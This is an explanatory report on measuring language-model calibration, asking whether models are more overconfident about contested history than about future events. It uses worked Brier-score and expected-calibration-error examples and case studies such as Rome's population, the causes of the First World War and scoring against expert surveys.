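# Are Language Models More Overconfident About Contested History Than About the Future?

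## What the question asks and how calibration is measured

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text from large collections of writing. Companies then train them further to answer questions, including questions about the past (why did an empire fall?) and the future (who will win the election?). The models often express how certain they are, either with a number, such as 90%, or with words, such as "almost certainly". Researchers call a model's probabilities calibrated when they match how often its answers prove right. For example, 80% of the claims to which a calibrated model assigns an 80% probability are true. A model is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than its record supports. The question in this report is whether models are more overconfident about disputed history than about future events. No published study seems to have tested the same current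 models on matched sets of both kinds of question.

### Two questions for one model

FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes an October 2025 forecasting question about whether New York's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that the primary had drawn 1.1 million ballots and that general elections had usually drawn 1.22 times as many, which implies 1.34 million. But the agent called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a 25% chance of exceeding 1.3 million, and more than 2 million people ended up voting.

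FutureSearch counts this as underconfidence, because the agent did not stick to the result of its own calculation. The outcome could also suggest overconfidence, since the agent gave "no" a 75% chance and the answer was "yes", but one miss is weak evidence. Events with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, and this forecast came from an audit of the agent's worst ones. To show that the agent was overconfident, someone would have to collect many of its answers at around 75% confidence and find that clearly fewer than three quarters were correct.

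Now suppose someone asks the same model whether a Latin-speaking population stayed in Dacia, roughly today's Romania, after the Roman army and administration left in the 270s. Romanian historians have mostly answered yes and traced the modern Romanians back to this population. Many Hungarian historians have argued that the Romanians' ancestors came north from the Balkans centuries later. There is little written evidence. The question has a true answer, but no result will be announced to settle it. If the model answers "yes, 95%", a critic can object that 95% goes beyond the evidence, or that specialists are split far more evenly than 95 to 5. Neither objection establishes how often the model is wrong when it gives an answer 95%.

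It is not obvious which answer to score. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that a model's stance on a historical claim changed with the structure of the prompt. Answers on intricate topics also differed between Romanian, Hungarian and Russian, and answers varied considerably even across identical runs. A tester who gets a confidence of 95% once, in one language, may therefore get a different figure the next time.

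### The measures

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines calibration as a property of a set of predictions, and adds that there may be no reason to expect an arbitrary set to be calibrated. So we can't infer that a model is well calibrated on late antiquity because it is well calibrated on sports results, without some further argument.

Take a set of $N$ answers. For answer number $i$, let $c_i$ be the probability the model gives to the answer it has chosen, and let $o_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of right answers:

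$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i$$

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, usually given in percentage points:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i$$

Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the percentage of answers that are correct, so a negative value means underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition from psychology to eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Averaged over the paper's question sets, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, so they were 9 points overconfident.

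The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probability and what turned out to be the case:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty in a wrong answer every time. Expected calibration error starts by sorting the answers into bins by stated confidence, say 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin $m$, which holds $n_m$ answers, it takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, drops the sign, and averages the gaps by the size of the bins:

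$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions, states 90% confidence in each answer, and gets seven right. Its overconfidence is 90 − 70 = 20 points. Each right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so the score is $(7 \times 0.01 + 3 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.25$. A model that wrote 50% next to every answer would score 0.25 as well, because $(0.5)^2$ is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. The three wrong answers have cost the model everything it gained from the seven right ones. Here are the same ten answers with three different levels of stated confidence:

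| Stated confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 of 10 | +20 points | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 7 of 10 | −20 points | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution, which is the ability to tell cases apart. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) use this decomposition to study human judgment in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*. With seven answers right out of ten, the variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Resolution is zero because the model gave every answer the same probability. Stating 90% adds a penalty of $(0.9-0.7)^2 = 0.04$. Stating 70% adds no penalty, but the score is still 0.21 even though calibration is perfect.

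Suppose the model had kept 90% for the seven right answers but given 50% for the three wrong ones. Its Brier score would fall to 0.082, although it would still be 8 points overconfident. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity and distinguish it from calibration. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Someone who gives every baseball team a 50% chance of winning is well calibrated, as Tannenbaum and colleagues point out, but these forecasts don't show which team is more likely to win a particular game.

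### What expected calibration error leaves out

In the table, the rows for 90% and 50% have the same expected calibration error and the same Brier score. Only the overconfidence column shows that one model claims too much and the other too little. This happens with real models too. Michael and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on true-or-false trivia, where it stated 95.6% confidence on average and was right 83.1% of the time. On reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, it stated 84.2% and was right 97.7% of the time. The calibration errors are 0.12 and 0.14, which look like nearly the same fault. In fact the model was about 12 points overconfident on the trivia and 14 points underconfident on the reading passages. If the two sets had been history and forecasts, a comparison of calibration errors would have missed the whole difference. (Part of this contrast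 comes from difficulty, since hard questions tend to produce overconfidence and easy ones underconfidence.)

Average overconfidence can also hide opposite errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to twenty historical answers, ten about dates and ten about causes, and gets all ten dates but only six causes right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so both average overconfidence and calibration error are zero, even though the model is 20 points underconfident about dates and 20 points overconfident about causes. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) deals with this kind of cancellation and warns that the regions where a model is miscalibrated may not match any category a person would think to check. *V-ECE* (2026) partly addresses the problem by splitting calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts, which add up to the total. For yes-or-no questions,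 subtracting the underconfident part from the overconfident part gives average overconfidence. The split shows the direction of the error, but a tester still has to separate the dates from the causes by hand.

Calibration results can also mislead when it is unclear which outcome a stated probability refers to. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from a prediction market and asked for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that Nel ran with extended reasoning, had a calibration error of 0.395, by far the worst of the five. According to Nel's calibration table, it was right in only 34% of the cases where it stated 90% or more. But another table in the paper reports that it was wrong on 28% of its answers above 90%, and so right on about 72%. Most likely, GPT-5.2 gave its confidence in whichever answer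 it had picked, and the scoring treated this number as the probability of "yes". A confident and correct "no" would then count as a confident mistake. The model still looks overconfident when its average confidence (80%) is compared with its accuracy (65%), but by 15 points rather than 40.

### Past, future and two kinds of uncertainty

For a language model, the line between past and future is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training text contains little or nothing, rather than today's date. A forecast is a probability that a model gives to an event before the outcome is known. When a tester asks about an event that has already happened, the outcome may have reached the model through its training text or a search engine, which researchers call leakage. *Hindcast* (2026) points out that such a test can measure how well a model recalls the result rather than how well it forecasts.

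Cutoffs are also imprecise. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cutoff of January 2025 according to the developer and April 2024 according to the model itself, but it measured boundaries at February 2023 and December 2024. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, that its cutoff was November 2023. The model then gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. The researchers concede that it could have guessed, since a visit was already under discussion in October.

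The Dacia question calls for a retrodiction, a judgment from incomplete evidence about what happened in the past or why. (Paleka and colleagues use the word to mean testing forecasters on events that have already resolved, also called backtesting.) A retrodiction and a forecast can have the same probability but different sources of uncertainty. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) illustrates the difference with the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Barack Obama described the chance that bin Laden was inside as "a 55/45 situation". That uncertainty was epistemic, meaning it came from missing knowledge of a settled fact, and better intelligence could have settled the matter. The uncertainty about whether the raid would succeed was partly aleatory, meaning it came from chance in how events turn out. Success depended partly on machinery and luck,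 and would have varied if the troops could have run the raid many times.

People treat an outcome that is settled but unknown differently from one that hasn't happened yet, even when the odds are the same. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment in which children aged four to six placed trays under an orange door and a green door to catch a coloured block. Before the experimenter drew the block, most children put a tray under each door. Once the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one. Adults showed a similar pattern in a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, cited by Tannenbaum and colleagues. Participants claimed complete certainty on 25% of trivia answers but on only 1.3% of forecasts of basketball games. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' own experiments, people gave more extreme probabilities when they saw a question as knowable, but they weren't right any more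 often.

This is a decent reason to suspect that models trained on human writing might be surer about the past, but it isn't evidence that they are, and trivia questions have agreed answers, which contested history lacks. Questions about the past and the future can also each involve both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Which label fits depends on what the analysis takes as given. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with the coin toss, which counts as chance until someone knows the coin's exact physical state, and from then on the doubt is a matter of knowledge. New York's turnout was partly knowable in October 2025, as the agent's arithmetic showed. And a historian who says that Rome would have kept Dacia but for the Goths is making a claim about events that never happened, in which luck would have played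 some part.

### Three claims inside one question

"Models are too sure about contested history" can mean at least three things, and they need not be true together.

- Models may be too sure of uncertain facts. They would put 95% on a population having stayed in Dacia, and claims like that would prove true much less often than 95% of the time.
- Models may be too sure of one causal explanation. Rome may have left Dacia because of pressure from the Goths, the cost of the frontier, or the need for troops elsewhere. All of these can be true at once, so a probability for "the Goths" means little until the question says whether it asks for a contributing cause, the main cause, or a cause without which Rome would have stayed.
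- Models may merely write about the past in a settled tone. "The Romanised population remained in the province" contains no probability at all. The same model, asked for a number, might write 60%.

A confident tone is therefore weak evidence of numerical overconfidence, and a model that sounds cautious can still give overconfident numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) measured how often a model expressed certainty in situations that called for uncertainty. The model did so in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when the test measured whether it would abstain, and 80% when it had to pick a number on a scale. It would have seemed fairly cautious from its wording alone, so the way a tester asks for confidence can change the conclusion.

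Scoring forecasts is straightforward in principle. Paleka and colleagues describe the gold standard as asking questions before the outcomes exist, waiting, and scoring the answers as the questions resolve. This can take months or years, but every question eventually has an outcome $o_i$. Most historical disputes never do. A new document or a better dating method may settle some kinds of dispute, but the Dacia question has no resolution date. A tester can collect a thousand stated probabilities about such disputes and calculate the average confidence, but will have no accuracy to subtract from it. Using only historical questions with agreed answers would avoid this problem, but it would exclude the contested ones.

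## Sorting disputed historical questions by what could settle them

Historians disagree for different reasons, and the reason affects whether anyone can score a probability given to an answer. The records that would settle a question may be lost. In other cases, plenty of records may survive, but historians disagree about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, or about what to call the result. One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine a complete recording of the past and ask how much of the dispute would remain after everyone had watched it.

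- A poorly evidenced fact has a definite answer that the surviving evidence doesn't reveal. The population of the Roman Empire is an example. Someone with the recording could count the people, and the dispute would be over.
- A causal explanation is an account of why something happened, for example why the First World War broke out. The recording would reveal what each government knew and wanted, which would help a lot, but not what would have happened if Germany had held Austria-Hungary back.
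- An interpretive or moral judgment is a view of what an event amounted to, or whether it was good. Two viewers could agree about everything in the recording and still disagree about whether the western Roman Empire "fell" or gradually turned into something else.
- Denial is the rejection of an event that surviving evidence already establishes, such as the Holocaust. Historians don't need the recording here, and denial is not a scholarly dispute.

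One topic can raise several kinds of disputed question. Whether Latin speakers stayed in Dacia after Rome left is a factual question with poor evidence, why Rome left is a causal question, and whether Rome was wise to leave is a question of judgment.

### The population of the Roman Empire

Rome held regular censuses in its provinces from the time of Augustus, the first emperor, but almost all the results are lost. The University of St Andrews' *How should historians represent mathematically what we know about the population* (2018) reviews the estimates historians have made without them. The German historian Karl Julius Beloch put the empire's population at about 54 million in 14 CE, the year Augustus died. He later raised this to 70–80 million because he thought he had underestimated Gaul and some other regions. Bruce Frier's influential estimate for the same period is about 46 million.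 Estimates for the peak, in the second century, range from about 60 million to Beloch's upper figure of 100 million.

Much of the disagreement goes back to a few census totals for Roman citizens, which both sides use. Scheidel (2007), in *Roman population size*, sets them out. In the third and second centuries BCE the totals hover around 300,000. The census of 70/69 BCE gives about 900,000, and the next surviving total, from 28 BCE, is 4,063,000. Rome had extended citizenship to more of Italy in the meantime, but not to nearly enough people to explain the jump. Either the earlier censuses had missed a great many citizens, or Augustus had started to count a different group. Historians read the figure for 28 BCE in three ways:

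| Reading | Whom the 4,063,000 includes | Citizens in 28 BCE | Everyone in Italy under Augustus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low count | All citizens, including women and children | A little over 4 million | 5.5–6.5 million |
| Intermediate | Citizens who were legally independent, including widows and orphans | About 10 million | About 11 million |
| High count | Adult men only | About 13.5 million | 15–16 million |

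Beloch and Peter Brunt are the best-known defenders of the low count, and Elio Lo Cascio is a leading defender of the high one. No ancient source explicitly mentions the switch that the low count depends on, but the written sources for Augustus's reign are fairly poor. Historians have argued about whether such a change would have suited Augustus's conservatism, and Scheidel calls these arguments untestable and "a matter of taste".

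The choice matters well beyond Italy. Caraher (2013), in *Settlement, Urbanization, and Population*, notes that historians have tended to extrapolate from their Italian figure to the whole empire. If the provinces were as densely populated as Italy was under the high count, the empire would have held up to 160 million people. Scheidel calculates this total as an objection to the high count, since the region didn't reach it until the middle of the nineteenth century, and no one offers it as an estimate. The low count is awkward too, because it leaves northern Italy with perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 million people, when the region probably had 6 or 7 million in 1300.

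Field surveys haven't settled which count is right. The archaeologist Robert Witcher estimates that the countryside near Rome had 49 people per square kilometre of farmland, which fits the low count. The high count needs 100 to 120. But surveyors miss small farms. Scheidel calculates that if they missed half of them, the density rises to 63, and if they missed 80–85%, the high count fits as well. So the answer depends on an assumption about how many farms were missed, which nobody can check.

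Coin hoards are more promising. As UConn Today reported, Peter Turchin and Walter Scheidel used the dates when hoards were buried as a record of violence and upheaval. Their model implies that the population fell after 100 BCE. In Live Science's *Ancient Rome's Real Population Revealed*, Scheidel calls the model "much more consistent with the low count" but is not sure that it proves the case by itself. ACOUP's *How Many People?* (2023) considers the Italian debate largely settled, with about 6 million free people by the early empire. That may be right, but most scholars already preferred the low count in 2007, when Scheidel warned that historical research "cannot be reduced to a popularity contest".

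The population of the whole empire is still unsettled, and estimates have been rising. Scheidel (2022), in *Roman economic performance and inequality*, cites a new estimate of 13.4 million people in cities of 5,000 or more, extrapolated from archaeological remains. If these were 15% of the population, the empire had almost 90 million people, and if they were 22%, it had about 60 million. New work on single towns could change the urban figure again. For example, University of Colorado Boulder (2024) reported a peak estimate of about 5,500 people for Silchester, in southern England, which is higher than earlier estimates. Finding a lost document could help more than this work on towns. A text that explained whom Augustus counted would settle how to read the census, and a set of provincial returns would give direct evidence of the total.

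### A probability for a fixed number

On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly someone believes a claim, given the evidence, so it can mean the same thing for the past as for the future. The University of St Andrews post adopts this view, which is the usual reply to the worry that it is odd to give a probability for a fixed fact about the past. For example, the Roman Empire had some particular number of inhabitants in 164 CE, but people can still be more or less confident that it had more than 80 million. Jew and Lavan discuss this worry in *Probabilistic Modelling in Ancient History* by comparing a coin toss with the distance between Cambridge and St Andrews. Doubt about the population is epistemic, like doubt about the distance. A research project at the university set out to apply methods used for uncertainty about the future to ancient history.

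Scheidel supplies the numbers for a worked case. To estimate the size of the Roman economy, he assumed a minimum population of 60 million, a maximum of 90 million and a most likely value of 70 million. He then used a triangular distribution, in which the probability climbs from zero at the minimum to its highest point at the most likely value and falls back to zero at the maximum. The probability of a population above 80 million is the share of the triangle's area to the right of 80:

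$$P(\text{above 80 million}) = \frac{(90-80)^2}{(90-60)(90-70)} = \frac{100}{600} \approx 17\%$$

A language model that put 95% on "more than 80 million" would be far from the 17% given here. It might still be right, since the 17% reflects one historian's assumptions and the true number is unknown. The triangular distribution also gives no chance to Beloch's 100 million, which is surely too strict. Scheidel chose the distribution for an economic simulation, and other bounds would give other probabilities.

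Small changes in wording can greatly change how much confidence a claim deserves. A press release, Nature Asia's *Digital map increases Roman Empire road network by 100,000 kilometres* (2025), gives the empire "over 55 million" people at its height. All the peak estimates above exceed 55 million, so a model could reasonably assign very high confidence to "over 55 million" and much lower confidence to "about 55 million".

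Historians can sometimes turn a vague dispute into a question with a threshold. They have long argued about how many free people in the provinces were already Roman citizens in 212 CE, when the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to almost everyone. Some wrote of a "flood tide" of new citizens and others of "limited" enfranchisement, but both phrases are too vague to score. Lavan (2016), in *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE*, broke the problem into about forty quantities, such as the size of the army and the average length of service, simulated the spread of citizenship year by year, and concluded that the share of citizens was extremely unlikely to exceed a third. A language model can give a probability that the share was above that threshold.

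A lot of uncertainty can remain after this kind of work. Jew and Lavan revisit a 1988 estimate of how many people the farmland around Athens could feed. The estimate has seven uncertain inputs, each with a low, a likely and a high value, which makes $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. The results range from 23,000 to 500,000 people, and more than 80% of them fall between 30,000 and 210,000, which is still a sevenfold range. Giving only the original best guess of 132,000 leaves out this uncertainty.

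### The causes of the First World War

The evidence for 1914 is plentiful. A Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo on 28 June. On 5 and 6 July Germany gave Austria-Hungary the "blank cheque", a promise to stand by it against Serbia. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Historians on all sides accept these dates and work from largely the same diplomatic papers.

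Fritz Fischer (1961), in *Griff nach der Weltmacht*, argued that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a general war and bore a substantial share of the responsibility for it. He drew attention to the September Programme, a list of war aims from September 1914 that included annexations and a German-led economic bloc in central Europe. But the list was drawn up a month into the war, so it is weak evidence of why the war began. In a second book, in 1969, Fischer went further, arguing that German leaders had been steering towards war since a meeting between the Kaiser and his military chiefs in December 1912. Gerhard Ritter, a fierce critic of Fischer, thought that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had miscalculated while trying to protect a weakening ally.

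Christopher Clark (2012), in *The Sleepwalkers*, gave much more space to Serbia, Russia and France, and called the outbreak of war "a tragedy, not a crime". He preferred to ask how the war came about and was wary of looking for a culprit. John Röhl, a biographer of the Kaiser, objected that this played down the evidence of German intentions. The two sides mostly agree about who did what on which day, but they disagree about what leaders in Berlin expected to follow from the blank cheque, how free Russia was to wait, and whether a historian should apportion blame at all.

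A newly found document could still shift the argument about expectations. Kurt Riezler, an aide to Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, kept a diary, but the entries for July 1914 survive on loose sheets, and the historian Bernd Sösemann argued in 1983 that Riezler had rewritten them later. The originals would be valuable evidence of what the chancellor thought he was risking. Surviving copies of Prussian army papers might also help, since bombing in 1945 destroyed most of the army's archive. Such finds would probably narrow the dispute without ending it, because part of it concerns what Russia or Austria-Hungary would have done in a situation that never arose.

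### What "X caused Y" could mean

We can't assign a probability to "Germany caused the war" as it stands, because it isn't clear what would make it true. One option is to restate it as a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, we could ask whether Germany and Russia would have been at war by the end of 1914 if Germany had refused on 5 July to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia.

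Someone could be 80% sure that there would have been no such war without the blank cheque, and also 80% sure that there would have been none without Russia's mobilisation. These probabilities can add up to 160% because both causes may have been necessary, just as a fire can need both a spark and dry wood. A model can therefore assign a high probability to one cause without having to assign a low one to the others.

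Another option is to give each country a share of responsibility, say 60% for Germany, 25% for Austria-Hungary and 15% for everyone else. These shares must add up to 100%, but the 60% doesn't measure certainty. A historian could be 90% sure that Germany's share was more than half. If a model writes "Germany, 60%", a tester has to know whether the figure is a share or a probability. Shares also tend to bring in moral judgments, since people usually assign more responsibility to a reckless government than to a frightened one.

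Philosophers disagree about whether causal questions in history have true answers. Carl Hempel argued in 1942 that explaining an event, in history as in physics, means showing that it followed from earlier conditions under general laws. David Lewis proposed in his 1973 paper *Causation* that, in the simplest case, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. He judged this by the possible worlds most like ours where the first event does not happen. On either view, a causal claim can be true even if nobody ever finds out, much like a claim about the Roman population.

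Michael Oakeshott (1933), in *Experience and Its Modes*, doubted that historians should single out causes. On this view, historians explain a change by giving a fuller account of the events that led up to it. Hayden White (1973), in *Metahistory*, argued that historians shape their material into plots such as tragedy or comedy, and that the evidence doesn't determine which plot they use. William Dray took a more moderate position in a 1978 article on the origins of the Second World War. Dray found that historians disagreed partly because they used different concepts of cause, so they could agree about the events and still disagree about "the cause".

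These doubts seem much stronger against a ranking of causes, or a whole story of how the war came, than against a narrow counterfactual. Whether a historian tells the story as a tragedy or a comedy has no obvious bearing on whether Russia would have mobilised that summer. But the answer to a narrow counterfactual can depend on luck. If the crisis could have gone either way after a German refusal, then on Lewis's account it may be false that war would have followed and also false that war would not have followed. At most, someone could be right about the chance of war, which might be 30%. Single events that forecasters predict can also depend on luck, but those events have outcomes, and a tester can pool many of them.

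### Whether the western Roman Empire fell

Historians agree that the western empire lost its last emperors in the 470s and that several kingdoms replaced it. Peter Brown (1971), in *The World of Late Antiquity*, described the centuries around this event as a period of religious and cultural invention, especially in the eastern Mediterranean. Walter Goffart (1980), in *Barbarians and Romans*, called the fall of the west "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". Bryan Ward-Perkins (2005), in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, thought such language hid a disaster, and pointed to the disappearance of good pottery, tiled roofs and small change from ordinary people's lives.

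Brown and Ward-Perkins could agree on everything about the pottery and the new religious life and still disagree, because they weigh these things differently and look at different regions and periods. Evidence can still change such views, because they rest partly on facts. For example, Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten reported in 2005 that average heights in Europe, estimated from skeletons, rose in the fifth and sixth centuries. This counts against the view that life simply got worse, although people may have grown taller because there were fewer of them to feed.

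If a model is asked whether Rome fell and answers "yes, 80%", the number could be a guess at how many specialists would agree, or a measure of how well the word "fell" fits. It isn't the probability that the answer is right unless someone first defines a fall. A moral realist would say that "the fall was a bad thing" is true or false, but a tester would still have no way to mark the answer. The tester could instead ask about a factual component, such as whether people in Italy were taller on average in 550 than in 350, or ask what specialists believe, which a survey could settle.

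### Where scholarly dispute ends

Historians often revise well-known facts, including facts about the Holocaust. A Soviet commission claimed in 1945 that four million people had died at Auschwitz. Franciszek Piper, a historian at the Auschwitz museum, later used deportation records to estimate about 1.1 million, which historians broadly accept. They have also argued for decades about when the Nazi leadership decided on genocide. None of this casts doubt on whether the genocide happened.

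A good sign of denial is a double standard for evidence, where the denier demands impossible proof for one side and accepts almost anything for the other. David Irving, a British writer, sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier. Richard Evans, an expert witness for the defence, checked Irving's claims against their sources and found repeated distortions, all in Hitler's favour. In 2000 the judge ruled that Irving had deliberately misrepresented the evidence.

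Holding a minority view is not a sign of denial. The minority who defend the high count argue from the same census figures as everyone else. Fischer was in a minority among West German historians in 1961, and the foreign ministry later withdrew its funding for one of his lecture tours, but he cited documents that his critics could check.

In a calibration test, an event that some people deny is still a fact with an agreed answer. A model that put 70% on the existence of gas chambers at Auschwitz would be 30 points underconfident on that question. A tester who classified the question as "contested history" might mistake that underconfidence for appropriate caution.

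### A sorting test for question writers

A question writer can apply the following checks in order.

1. Ask whether specialists who know the evidence disagree, and whether they could name a find or an argument that would change their minds. If all the dissent comes from people who explain away every document, treat the question as settled.
2. Ask whether two honest people with the complete recording would have to give the same answer. If so, the question concerns a fact. Add a date, a place and, for a quantity, a threshold inside the range of published estimates. "More than 80 million in 164 CE" is a fair test of the Roman case, and "more than 20 million" is not.
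3. If the recording would leave the answer open, look for a causal claim, including a hidden one in words such as "led to" or "because of". Rewrite it as a counterfactual that names the change, the outcome and a deadline. It can then carry a probability, although nobody will be able to check it directly.
4. If the disagreement is about a word or a value, replace the question with one about a factual component, or ask what specialists believe.
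5. Note the works on each side and their dates, because disputes close. A question about Italy's population under Augustus may have been wide open in 2007 and much less so by 2023.

"Did the Romans stay in Dacia?" passes the first check but not the second, because viewers of the recording could disagree about who counted as a Roman and how many had to stay for the answer to be yes. "Did more than 50,000 people north of the Danube speak Latin as their first language in 400 CE?" passes both.

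## Scoring confidence when historians disagree

For a dispute with no agreed answer, such as the one over Dacia, a tester can compare the model's probabilities with the views of specialists, wait for evidence that nobody has published yet, or check whether the model's answers contradict one another. Waiting for new evidence is the only one of these methods that measures overconfidence directly, but it works for few disputes.

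### Comparing a model with specialists

Suppose 60% of the specialists on a question hold view A and 40% hold view B. These shares are the expert distribution. A model gives A a probability of 95%. To score it, we can pick a specialist at random and treat that person's view as the outcome. The model's Brier score, the squared distance between its probability and the outcome, is 0.0025 if the specialist holds A and 0.9025 if the specialist holds B. On average it is

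$$0.6 \times 0.0025 + 0.4 \times 0.9025 = 0.3625$$

A model that gave A 60% would average $0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24$. For any expert share $q$ and stated probability $c$, the expected score is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = q(1-q) + (c-q)^2$$

The term $q(1-q)$, here 0.24, comes from the specialists' disagreement, and no answer can avoid it. The rest is the penalty for stating 95% instead of the specialists' 60%, which is the squared gap between them, $0.35^2 = 0.1225$.

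Counting the majority view as correct makes calibration scores misleading, as Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. If historians split 60/40 on every question in a set, a model that always gives the majority view 60% would be scored as right every time and so look 40 points underconfident, while a model that always gives it 95% would look almost perfectly calibrated. Baan and colleagues instead compare the model's probabilities with the whole spread of human answers.

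For history, this requires surveys of specialists. Whaples (1995), in *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians?*, sent forty propositions to 178 members of the Economic History Association, about half in economics and half in history, and 48% replied. They could agree, agree with provisos or disagree. Here are four of the propositions, with the percentage of each group that gave each answer:

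| Proposition | Economists: agree / with provisos / disagree | Historians: agree / with provisos / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery was economically moribund on the eve of the Civil War | 0 / 2 / 98 | 3 / 3 / 95 |
| Monetary forces were the primary cause of the Great Depression | 14 / 33 / 52 | 17 / 17 / 66 |
| New Deal policies as a whole lengthened and deepened the Depression | 27 / 22 / 51 | 6 / 21 / 74 |
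| After the Civil War, economic competition among whites did much to protect Black Southerners from coercion | 26 / 40 / 34 | 0 / 22 / 78 |

The slavery proposition gives a tester a clear target, but the New Deal one doesn't. Among economists, 27% agree with it outright, and 49% agree if we include those with provisos. Among historians, the figures are 6% and 27%. So the "right" probability could be anywhere from 6% to 49%, depending on which group the tester uses and what counts as agreement. The answers are also three decades old, and only about 41 economists answered this question, so chance alone could move their 49% by some 15 points in either direction.

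A much larger survey, *Seeking Scientific Consensus* (Buchner, Rose and colleagues, 2026), asked 352 experts, mostly economists, about a single dispute. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in 2001 that Europeans built worse institutions in colonies where settlers died in large numbers, and that these institutions still hold back incomes. David Albouy objected in 2012 that 36 of their 64 countries had no mortality data of their own. Asked whom they agreed with more, 38% of those who answered leaned towards the original authors, 51% leaned towards Albouy, and 11% were neutral. Respondents agreed strongly that institutions matter for development but much less with the specific link to settler mortality, so a tester who asked the model the broad question and scored it against answers to the narrow one would get a meaningless score. Only about 10% of the experts contacted through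 their citations took part, and critics of the original paper may have been keener to reply.

Surveys about causes may not yield probabilities. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to rate from 0 to 6 how strongly various factors contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. Small population size averaged 4.44, climate 3.20 and modern humans' cognitive advantages 2.19. These ratings measure strength of contribution, so 4.44 out of 6 is not a 74% probability that population size was the cause. A tester could ask the model for ratings on the same scale, but that would compare opinions about each factor's strength without measuring certainty. About 30% of respondents answered "don't know" about epidemics, which a distribution of yes and no answers would omit.

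### A share of experts is not a probability

The main objection to scoring against an expert distribution is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. The share can be higher or lower than that probability. Whaples similarly notes that minority views in the survey need not be wrong.

Suppose every specialist examines the Dacia evidence and is 60% sure that Latin speakers stayed. If a survey asks them to choose yes or no, they all choose yes, so the expert share is 100% although nobody is more than 60% sure. A survey can reduce this problem by asking how confident each expert is. In the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets' *Fogel on Slavery*, a panel of economists considered whether slavery in the United States ended for social and political reasons rather than because it was unprofitable. About 31% of those who gave an opinion strongly agreed, and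 weighting by confidence raised this to 45%. But weighting gives more influence to the most confident people, who aren't necessarily the best informed. Asking each specialist for a probability would be better.

A vote share can also understate the probability that the majority is right. Suppose 100 specialists judge independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. If we start from even odds and they split 60 to 40, the majority view has odds of $1.5^{20}$ to 1 in its favour, a probability above 99.9%. With only five such specialists and a 3–2 split, the probability is 60%. Real historians read the same sources and one another's books, so 100 of their opinions carry far less information than those of 100 independent judges, though nobody knows how much less.

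In the worked example, 95% is a bad answer if the majority view really has a 60% chance of being true. But if its chance is above 77.5%, halfway between 60% and 95%, then 95% has a better expected Brier score than 60%. The penalty of 0.1225 is therefore a fair measure of the answer's distance from the specialists' split, but it measures overconfidence only if that split is a good guide to the truth.

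Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that expert opinion is still evidence. Vaesen and colleagues call the prevalence of a scientific view a fallible indication of its truth, and a model that departs from a divided field by 35 points should be able to cite an argument that the specialists have missed or misjudged. This seems right for large gaps, but it doesn't justify treating a gap of 5 or 10 points as an error. The reply also allows that the field could be wrong. Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, argued that population factors can't explain the Neanderthals' extinction on their own, because they are entangled with competition and the environment.

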